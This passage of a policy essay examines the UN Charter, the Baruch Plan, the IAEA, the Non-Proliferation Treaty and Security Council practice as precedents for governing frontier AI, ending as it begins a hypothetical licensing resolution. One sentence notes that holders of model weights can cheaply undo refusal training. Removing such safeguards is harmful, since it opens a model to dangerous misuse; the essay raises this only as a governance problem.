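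These lessons come from a single case, so their use for AI is limited. The Charter was written by allies who were about to win a war against a common enemy, whereas an AI agreement would have to include rivals who are competing over the technology. Governments in 1945 also controlled the armies they were negotiating about, but private companies build the leading AI models, and the San Francisco conference doesn't show how to involve them in negotiations.

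### How the Charter protects sovereignty

This section mainly discusses about twenty of the Charter's 111 articles. Article 2(1) makes the sovereign equality of members the organisation's first principle. The committee that drafted it explained that states are equal in law, enjoy the rights inherent in full sovereignty, and can expect others to respect their territory and independence, but should also carry out their international duties faithfully. Under this definition, a government could not use sovereign equality to excuse breaking an AI treaty. The definition is closer to Gentz's idea of equality than to Barbosa's, and has to be, because the Charter gives five members powers that the rest lack.

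Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Several delegations at San Francisco demanded the reference to territory and independence because they found the original wording too vague. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. A state using this right must immediately report its actions to the Council. On its plain wording, Article 51 would not allow a government to bomb a rival's data centre out of fear of what the rival might build there, though governments have argued for wider readings.

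Under Article 2(7), the UN may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. The Dumbarton Oaks version had covered only matters that were "solely" domestic according to international law. The sponsors replaced "solely" with "essentially" and dropped the reference to international law, which left governments more room to decide what was domestic. Uruguay, Belgium and Peru regretted the loss of a legal test. A government could use the broader wording to argue that the UN may not intervene in how it licenses AI companies or what it allows them to train.

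The powers of the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, also leave sovereignty largely intact. Article 11 lets the Assembly discuss disarmament and the regulation of armaments and make recommendations, but it must refer anything that requires action to the Security Council. The specialised agencies covered by Article 57, such as those for health or food, each rest on a separate treaty that states can decline to join. Article 59 requires the UN to start negotiations for new agencies where appropriate, so an AI agency for economic and social purposes would need no change to the Charter.

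### How the Charter overrides sovereignty

Article 2(7) ends with an exception: the protection for domestic matters does not apply to enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Members give the Security Council primary responsibility for peace under Article 24 and agree, under Article 25, to carry out its decisions. The procedure in Chapter VII runs as follows:

- *Article 39.* The Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter defines none of these. Several delegations wanted a definition of aggression, but the majority thought modern methods of warfare made one impossible.
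- *Article 40.* The Council may call for provisional measures to keep the situation from getting worse.
- *Article 41.* It may order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications.
- *Article 42.* If those would be inadequate, it may take military action.
- *Article 43.* Members undertake to provide forces, on terms to be settled in later agreements.

The last step never worked as planned. Cold War tensions left the Military Staff Committee, which was supposed to direct the Council's forces, effectively defunct by 1948. The Council's other powers do not depend on the committee. If the Council found that an AI project threatened the peace, the Charter would allow it to order every member to stop selling chips to the country responsible. Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under any other treaty, so a state could not cite a free-trade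 agreement as a reason to refuse.

The Council has less power to set general limits in advance. Article 26 makes it responsible for plans to regulate armaments, but it must submit those plans to the members, who are not obliged to agree. The drafters gave the Council strong powers for emergencies and expected lasting rules on weapons to come from negotiation.

### The arithmetic of votes and amendments

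The Council now has fifteen members, and under Article 27 a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no veto. Even if all five permanent members vote yes, they need four of the ten elected members to join them. Seven elected members can therefore block a resolution together, because the other three and the permanent five make only eight votes. A single permanent member can veto a resolution that the other fourteen support.

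Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but in practice an abstention does not count as a veto. So nine elected members could in theory pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstained.

Parties to a dispute must abstain from Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself. In practice, the Council can override the sovereignty of 188 of the UN's 193 members, and of the other five only if they allow it. This matters a great deal for AI because the five include the United States and China, which have the strongest AI developers.

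Changing these rules is harder than using them. Article 108 requires two-thirds of the General Assembly's members to adopt an amendment and two-thirds of the UN's members to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The UN has 193 member states (United Nations, 2025), so each stage requires 129 states, and any 65 can block an amendment. A permanent member can also block one alone by not ratifying it. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators could prevent ratification, because a treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

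Article 109 also allows a general conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call one, and no permanent member can veto the decision. But the conference's proposals would need the same ratifications as any other amendment. Several delegations at San Francisco had sought, but did not get, a way to revise the veto later without the permanent members' unanimous consent. The Charter put a review conference on the Assembly's agenda for 1955, but the conference never took place.

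Members have amended the Charter five times, always to change the number of seats or the number of votes a decision needs. The Assembly adopted the amendment enlarging the Council from eleven members to fifteen in December 1963, and it came into force twenty months later. A later amendment that only adjusted Article 109 to the larger Council took thirty months. No permanent member blocked these changes. An amendment written for a given year's AI models would probably come into force after several newer generations had appeared.

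UN practice has changed more easily than the Charter's text. Without amending the Charter, members accepted abstentions, gave China's seat to the government in Beijing instead of the one in Taipei in 1971, and let Russia take the Soviet Union's seat in December 1991. Governments that want the UN to deal with AI will probably look first at what they can do under the existing text.

### A charter from before the atomic bomb

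The delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, less than three weeks before the first atomic test on 16 July. In a 1953 speech (quoted in Common Dreams, 2020), Dulles, by then US Secretary of State, complained that it was a "pre-atomic-age charter", obsolete before it came into force. He thought the delegates would have written much stronger provisions on armaments if they had known about the bomb.

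But a few of the leaders did know about the bomb. On 25 April, the day the San Francisco conference opened, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned President Truman in a memorandum that a small nation might one day build such a weapon in secret and use it to conquer a much larger one. He wrote that no system of control yet considered would be adequate, and that a workable one would need "thoroughgoing rights of inspection". He later published the text in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947). A paper in the US State Department's records shows that by July he had come to doubt that any world organisation could control atomic energy while one of its dominant members was a police state.

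Stimson's memorandum makes Dulles's explanation look incomplete. Better-informed delegates might have written firmer language on armaments, but they would still have had to persuade Stalin to admit inspectors and the US Senate to accept them in the United States.

The gap Stimson identified is also the Charter's main weakness for governing AI. Of the six governance tasks, the Charter does most for enforcement, at least against states without a veto. It also helps with speed, because Article 28 requires the Council to be able to meet at any time, and the specialised agencies offer a way to share benefits. But it offers very little help in seeing what developers are building or verifying that they keep to agreed limits. The Council may investigate a dispute under Article 34, yet the Charter created no inspectors and gave nobody a standing right to enter a laboratory or factory. The United States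 first proposed adding such powers in June 1946, in the Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

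## 1946 to 1997: atomic weapons and other dangerous technologies under the Charter

The UN General Assembly first met on 10 January 1946, and its first resolution, two weeks later, dealt with the atomic bomb. *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* created an Atomic Energy Commission of the states on the Security Council plus Canada. The Assembly asked it for proposals on sharing basic science, keeping atomic energy peaceful, removing atomic bombs from national arsenals, and protecting states that complied against those that cheated. According to the UN voting record, 47 of the 51 members voted in favour and the other four did not vote.

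The Commission could only make recommendations, and it reported to the Security Council, where each permanent member had a veto. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the Soviet Union had insisted that the Commission report to the Council because it thought the Assembly would favour the Americans even more. The paper, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws lessons for AI from the atomic negotiations.

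### The American plan

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal was working out what the United States should propose. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants rejected two simpler schemes. They thought it unrealistic to rely on a promise not to use atomic weapons, and they thought inspection would fail if nations kept running dangerous plants themselves. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that nobody could police the resulting rivalry. An inspector who finds a national uranium plant has to work out what its owners mean to do with the product, whereas if only an international agency may run such plants, a national one is already a violation.

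The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate its own reactors. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would gain a decisive lead. States could still build power stations under licence, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or mixed with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. The consultants accepted that the plan would speed up the end of the American monopoly, which they expected to disappear anyway.

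Denaturing did not work the way the consultants had hoped, though they had warned that new discoveries might move the line between safe and dangerous activities.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Roosevelt had won Senate support for the Charter by involving senators early, but Truman's similar attempt meant losing some control over the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote important parts of it. He left most mining and refining to private companies, licensed and inspected by the Authority. He also added punishment for violations, whereas the report had relied on openness and US-Soviet cooperation, as Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it.

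Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces Bernard Baruch's speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Baruch opposed the veto because a violation would leave little time for debate. He estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but a country that seized a plant run by the proposed international Authority might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted the treaty to fix the penalties in advance. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said. He dismissed objections based on "narrow sovereignty" as a new name for isolationism.

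On paper, this covered all six tasks that governing AI may require. The Authority would do its own weapons research so it could recognise misuse by others. It would verify the agreed limits mainly by running the dangerous plants itself, and it would supply fuel and research materials for peaceful use. Automatic penalties were supposed to make enforcement certain and fast.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

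Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days later. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Only the US had atomic bombs, so it would have disarmed long before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

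Baruch's plan, by contrast, favored the United States. It began with a survey of uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would reveal its resources at the start, while the United States would keep making bombs until the control system was working. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its ore supplies. The plan required it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have left the process early with little loss.

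Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, they argued, the others could go to war without the Security Council's approval, and abolishing the veto would not make them fight if they didn't want to. This seems right about military action, but a rule without a veto might still have made it easier to organise sanctions against a smaller state protected by a great power.

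A harder problem was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, regard this trade-off between transparency and security as a basic obstacle to arms control. An AI agreement could face the same trade-off if inspectors checking that a laboratory was not training a forbidden model also learned how it trained its permitted ones.

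Evidence of Soviet intentions suggests that better drafting would not have helped. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collects papers from Stalin's archive, which show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

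### What happened in the vote

Accounts disagree on how the plan ended. Van der Merwe and Hadshar say a Soviet veto defeated it on 30 December 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe say the December vote took place in the Security Council and describe two abstentions as an effective veto.

Documents from the time show instead that the vote took place in the Atomic Energy Commission, which adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian delegation cabled these figures home that evening (*Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, 1946). The next day, Kihss reported the vote in the New York Herald Tribune as a triumph for the American plan (*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). Truman repeated the figures in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* (1947).

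Kihss thought the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. Gromyko had made a real concession by agreeing that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. But according to the Australian cable, the Soviets also objected that the report did not put the control system firmly under the Council and that a ban on the weapons should come first.

The actual veto came on 22 June 1948. By then the Commission had produced two more reports, and the United States asked the Council to approve the findings of all three. The resolution received nine votes, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine against. UK Parliament's *Russian use of veto* lists this as the 25th Soviet veto. Instructions from the US State Department (1948) to its delegate show that the United States expected the veto and wanted it on record before an Assembly debate. The department called a Soviet vote in favour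 an "unlikely event" and prepared a second resolution to use after the veto.

The Charter's veto did not cause the failure to bring atomic weapons under international control, because that effort had already failed before the Security Council voted. Without the veto, the Council could have approved the plan in 1948, but the Soviet Union could still have declined to sign the treaty.

### Lessons for AI, and their limits

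Zaidi and Dafoe's most hopeful lesson is that governments will seriously consider radical schemes when a technology frightens them enough. The United States officially offered to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body less than a year after using it. Zaidi and Dafoe add that support for such schemes may be shallow. Baruch and his team would back only a deal that cost the United States little, and they gave up on international control when they couldn't get one.

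The atomic monopoly also shows how leaders can overestimate their lead. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies might steal, though scientists repeatedly explained that the basic physics was public and that industrial skill mattered more. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A government that expects to stay ahead for a decade has less reason to make concessions, so a similar mistake about AI could be harmful.

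Zaidi and Dafoe also find that the scientists who campaigned for international control spent much of 1946 on a domestic dispute over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States. They record that many respectable people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, considered threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The United States never did so, partly because it had few bombs (13 at the end of 1947), poor intelligence on targets and a public tired of war. Countries that fear a rival's AI project might consider similar attacks, and data centres are easier to find than Soviet atomic plants were.

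Zaidi and Dafoe judge that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the Baruch Plan fail, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. If so, the secrecy and muddle they describe show how such negotiations can go wrong but do not explain why this one failed. They acknowledge that they studied only one case and that their evidence comes mostly from the American side.

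They also list many differences between the atomic bomb and AI. By 1946 the public had seen photographs of Hiroshima, whereas the worst risks of AI may come without such a warning. The value of more nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, but nobody has identified a similar plateau for AI. A few of their comparisons have become less convincing since 2021. For instance, they described today's great powers as much less locked in zero-sum rivalry than the superpowers of 1946, but the United States now restricts China's access to advanced chips.

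The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, reads the failure as evidence that states resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. That fits the Soviet refusal, but the Americans also would not give up anything important until they were satisfied with the controls. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted, partial enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. Events over the next half-century give this view a good deal of support.

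### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The Atomic Energy Commission closed in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body to spread the peaceful uses of the atom, and the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into force in July 1957. The new arrangement was close to the one Oppenheimer's group had rejected, since nations would own and run the plants and an international agency would inspect them.

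The Agency's two jobs are to promote atomic energy and to apply "safeguards", which are checks that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons. A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh the material, take samples, and compare the results with the state's accounts. They also leave seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves material between visits. This work is demanding because a bomb requires little material. The Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one.

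If inspectors find a breach, the Director General reports it to the Agency's Board of Governors, which calls on the state to put it right. The Board must also report the breach to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can cut off the Agency's help, ask for the return of materials and suspend a member's privileges, but only the Council can impose trade sanctions or order the use of force.

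No member of the Board has a veto. A permanent member of the Council can therefore block punishment but can't, by itself, stop the Agency from declaring that a state has broken the rules. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto from both steps. The Statute removes it only from the finding of a breach, which is close to Gromyko's concession in December 1946 that the veto would not apply to inspectors' everyday work.

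At first the safeguards covered mainly materials and equipment that the Agency had supplied or that states had volunteered. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, extended them to all nuclear material in member states that had no nuclear weapons.

### A bargain between unequal states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the five permanent members of the Security Council. These five may not help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and can claim help in developing it.

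The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats states as sovereign equals only in Gentz's sense, which allows them to have different rights. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and India has long called the treaty discriminatory.

The bargain has worked better than many expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between fifteen and twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and the number today is nine. American alliances are part of the reason, since they protected countries such as West Germany and Japan that could have built their own weapons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, gives more weight to the stigma the treaty attached to the bomb, and points out that the treaty has outlasted many agreements between Washington and Moscow. But the treaty came about 25 years after the bomb.

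An earlier agreement might have been possible. A scientific adviser from the time of the UN talks, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), recalled that the Soviet Union had made a proposal in 1947 very similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thought such a treaty in 1948 could have considerably slowed or even prevented the arms race. That seems optimistic, because the treaty would have required the Soviet Union to remain without a bomb while the United States had one, or the United States to give its bombs up. The 1968 treaty was acceptable to the great powers partly because each already had the nuclear weapons it was denying to others.

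An AI treaty of this kind would need a similar cut-off, perhaps based on which countries had trained models above a certain capability by a certain date. That date would be much harder to defend than 1967, because seismographs can detect a nuclear test, whereas a company can train a powerful model in secret. A country that promised not to build frontier AI would also give up far more of its economic future than one that promised not to build nuclear weapons.

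### The case of North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into force in April 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, once in 1990. The IAEA's analysis of samples from the site indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared places that appeared to hold nuclear waste, and showed American satellite photographs of them to its Board. North Korea refused, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the treaty, which any member may do on three months' notice.

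On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach and referred it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, by thirteen votes to none with China and Pakistan abstaining, but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

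The freeze lasted about eight years, until it broke down in late 2002 over a separate uranium programme. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions under Chapter VII five days later, thirteen and a half years after the Board's referral.

The inspectors did their job well, using chemical traces to detect a false declaration within months. What happened after the referral depended on what the great powers were willing to do, and the most useful result came from a deal outside the UN. The case also shows that a treaty is weak if a member can build up knowledge and equipment while belonging to it and then leave. An equivalent AI agreement could at least require a departing state to return or disable the chips it had acquired as a member.

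After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme in Iraq. They had regularly checked the country's declared nuclear material but had not detected the programme. In May 1997, the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places and lets them take environmental samples. States can choose whether to accept it.

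### Three later treaties

States went on to make agreements about other dangerous technologies under the Charter system, and gave them very different machinery.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another may complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint against itself. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries and secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

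Members negotiated a system of inspections from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The trade-off between transparency and security had arisen before, but this time private companies favoured secrecy.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is the best example of a treaty that kept up with new knowledge. Members can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list without amending the treaty. They must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The decision binds all members, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal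 notice. Members have always agreed without a vote, though the possibility of one may have helped.

The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals depleting the ozone layer, by the end of the century. In 1990 the members decided to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The protocol also restricts trade with non-members, which made staying out expensive, and has a fund that pays developing countries' costs of complying.

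An AI treaty could borrow this procedure by fixing the kinds of limit in its text and letting a large majority adjust the numbers. But the United States and China might insist on a veto over adjustments. CFCs gave no country a military advantage, and their manufacturers could soon sell substitutes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, imposes the most oversight on private business. Companies that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts must report them through their governments, and inspectors from a dedicated organisation in The Hague visit the plants. Under "managed access", a plant can cover equipment or limit what inspectors see to protect trade secrets, if it shows in some other way that it is complying. Large chemical companies supported the treaty, partly because they wanted to avoid its trade restrictions and any association with poison gas.

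A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless the organisation's Executive Council votes to stop it by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours, which is close to the reverse of a veto. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The US Congress also weakened the rule in 1998 by allowing the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

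### Which features carry over to AI

Microsoft recommends asking which functions of older institutions suit AI, rather than which single institution fits best. Where the atomic and chemical systems worked, it was because they controlled a physical input. AI's nearest equivalent is the advanced chip. McNamara suggests that governments could track the chips used to train AI models as they track weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Few companies can make the best chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power.

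The comparison with uranium is weaker once the chips are in use. A uranium sample shows how far someone has enriched it, but a chip looks the same whether it has been training a dangerous model or predicting the weather, so inspectors would need records of the computation. The threshold would also have to keep falling, because better software lets developers reach the same AI capability with less computing, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in thirty years as it is now. Roodman and Bye's figures on falling costs are for running models, not training them, but they show how quickly a fixed limit could become too loose. A rule on chips would need adjustments like the Montreal Protocol's, probably much more often.

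Model weights have no good atomic parallel. Nuclear safeguards depend on material accounts, which show a gap when a thief or a cheating government removes material. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. McNamara warns that much AI will be easy to replicate once somebody has paid for the innovation, which would put heavy pressure on any system that relies on stigma. A government can guard weights before release, as it guards weapon designs, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Controls would therefore have to apply before publication, or to the computing power needed to use the weights at scale.

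The role of private developers is an obstacle to governing AI, and the Chemical Weapons Convention offers the best precedent for dealing with it. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that governments ran the atomic programmes of the 1940s, while companies now develop most advanced AI and may continue regardless of what governments do. Inspectors have entered private chemical plants for decades under rules that protect trade secrets, and they can test for a banned substance without learning the whole process. At an AI company, though, the evidence of compliance, such as a training method or the results of an internal test, may itself be the trade secret. McNamara adds that the experts who would advise on AI rules are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists were.

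Dual use, where one technology has both peaceful and harmful applications, is probably the hardest problem. Inspectors can distinguish reactor fuel from bomb fuel by measuring enrichment, because most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5% and weapons usually need about 90%. The chemical and biological weapons treaties deal with less clear cases by basing their prohibitions on purpose and quantity. The same general-purpose AI model can help one user design a vaccine and another design a pathogen, and even a single copy matters.

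The Acheson-Lilienthal group hoped to solve this problem by denaturing nuclear fuel. AI developers attempt something similar when they train models to refuse dangerous requests. But people who have the weights can often undo that training for a small fraction of what the model cost to build. This is much easier than the separation work that the group's consultants thought would deter a bomb-maker in 1946.

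## 1950 to 2026: what the Security Council has done with its powers and whether they reach AI

The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons bind only the states that join them, and those states can leave, as North Korea did. The Security Council can bind every UN member at once, without ratification or a right to withdraw, so it is an obvious place to look for global rules on AI. Whether it could issue them depends on how its members have used its powers since 1950 and on the two leading AI countries, which both hold vetoes.

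### The veto record

By 7 April 2026 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes and blocked 265 proposals, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a tally on a website about Council procedure. The UN's own list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, records each veto without giving totals. Other counts differ slightly. The Catalan newspaper Ara, for example, reports 327.

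| Permanent member | All vetoes | Against applications for UN membership | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

China and Russia each cast one more veto in September 2026. China uses its veto much more than it once did, but since 1990 it has cast only two vetoes without Russia.

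Vetoes have become more common again. The research organisation Security Council Report (2026) counts seven vetoed drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Still, *United Nations Security Council voting data* (Dag Hammarskjöld Library, 2026) lists 2,815 resolutions adopted by the end of January 2026, or roughly ten for every proposal that a veto blocked. This ratio overstates how often the Council agrees, because diplomats often don't bring a draft to a vote if they know it will fail.

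Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate each veto within ten working days, unless it is already dealing with the matter in an emergency session. United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated to August 2026) lists 14 such debates and finds that the Assembly adopted no resolution in any of them. A permanent member that vetoed an AI rule would have to do little more than explain itself in public.

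### Wars with and without a permanent member

The Council's first big military action was possible because the Soviet Union, a permanent member, was absent. In 1950 its delegate was boycotting the Council because the government in Taipei held China's seat. When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June, the Council found a breach of the peace the same day, and two days later it recommended that members help South Korea. It could only recommend, since the forces promised in Article 43 did not exist. The United States led the troops that members sent. The Soviet delegate returned in August and vetoed further draft resolutions on Korea.

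In November 1950 the General Assembly passed the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. If a veto stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend, but not order, collective measures, including force.

The Council came closest to working as its founders intended after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. It condemned the invasion within hours and imposed a trade embargo four days later. In November it authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. After an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and created its own inspectors to check. The Council can therefore create inspectors even though the Charter doesn't provide for them, but Iraq let them in only after losing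 a war.

No permanent member had attacked anyone in either case. When one has, the Council has usually been unable to act. The Library's list shows that France and the United Kingdom vetoed drafts on their attack on Egypt in 1956, and that the Soviet Union vetoed one on its intervention in Hungary a few days later. The United States vetoed drafts on its invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. On 25 February 2022, a day after invading Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft that eleven members supported. The Council then called an emergency session of the Assembly, a procedural decision that cannot be vetoed. There, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw, but it did not.

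In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, and the United States could veto any draft condemning the attack. In April a draft on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which the war had largely closed to shipping, received eleven votes, with Colombia and Pakistan abstaining, as UN News' *Security Council* (2026) reports. Its supporters had weakened the text several times in the hope that Russia and China would abstain, according to Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*, but both vetoed it. Russia's ambassador objected that it blamed only Iran and ignored illegal attacks by Israel and the United States (JURIST's *Russia, China block UN Security Council resolution on Strait of Hormuz* gives both countries' reasons). Governments on each side still argued in the Charter's terms, which fits Krasner's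 "organized hypocrisy" fairly well.

A second vote on Iran matters more for AI. In September 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom used a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal to bring back UN sanctions on Iran, along with a panel of experts to monitor them. A year later, the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate. Eleven members agreed, but Russia and China vetoed the extension on 17 September 2026 (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The sanctions remain in force without the panel. China blamed the impasse on the United States for leaving the 2015 deal and then striking Iran during negotiations (Global Issues, 2026, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*). Russia had ended the equivalent panel on North Korea with a veto in March 2024.

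An AI rule could lose its monitors in the same way. If the Council had to renew their mandate every year, a single permanent member could veto the renewal, and the rule would stay in force with nobody checking compliance.

### How "threat to the peace" widened

The drafters of Article 39 were thinking mainly of armies crossing borders, but the Council has interpreted "threat to the peace" much more broadly. It applied the phrase to the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia in 1966 and to the famine and fighting inside Somalia in 1992, though both decisions still concerned particular places.

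Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 September 2001, treated international terrorism in general as a threat to the peace and ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. It had no end date and no target country. Much of the wording came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified by the time of the September 11 attacks. Seventeen days after the attacks, the Council made rules from that treaty binding on all states, whether or not they had ratified it.

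Resolution 1540 of April 2004 did something similar for weapons of mass destruction. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with states, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had just confessed to running a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. The resolution requires every state to pass laws barring terrorists and other private actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and exports.

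In September 2014 the Council went further in subject matter but demanded less of states. Resolution 2177 found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, even though there was no attacker and no government to punish. But the resolution did not cite Chapter VII, and it mostly urged states to help and to lift travel restrictions. It is therefore a good precedent for declaring AI a threat, but a poor one for ordering states to act on it.

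Many lawyers and governments dislike the Council acting as a lawmaker. India complained in the 2004 debate that the Charter had not given the Council such powers, and Pakistan argued that a body with so few members could not legislate for the world. The Charter's text gives them some support, because the Council is meant to respond to particular situations and, under Article 26, must submit general plans on armaments to UN members for agreement. The permanent members can also make rules for others and veto any attempt to enforce those rules against themselves.

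In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), Stefan Talmon accepted that the Council could legislate, but only within limits such as proportionality. Courts have rarely ruled on those limits. In 1995 the appeal judges of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal held that the Council's discretion under Article 39 is wide but not unlimited. They were judging whether the Council had lawfully created their own court, so they had a reason to read its powers broadly.

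Governments' conduct is probably a better guide than the theory. India and Pakistan both reported on how they were carrying out Resolution 1540. But compliance was slow. States were supposed to report to the Council's 1540 Committee by October 2004, and by April 2006, 129 had reported and 62 had not. By the committee's 2022 review, more than 180 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one report. The committee counted about 140 states with laws against proliferation by private actors in 2011, up from 65 in 2006. It has a handful of experts and no power to inspect, so nobody knows how well many of these laws work.

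### A resolution to license AI training

Suppose a member of the Council proposes requiring every state to pass a law on frontier AI. The law would forbid developers from training a model with more than a set amount of computation until the government had tested their safety measures and given them a licence.

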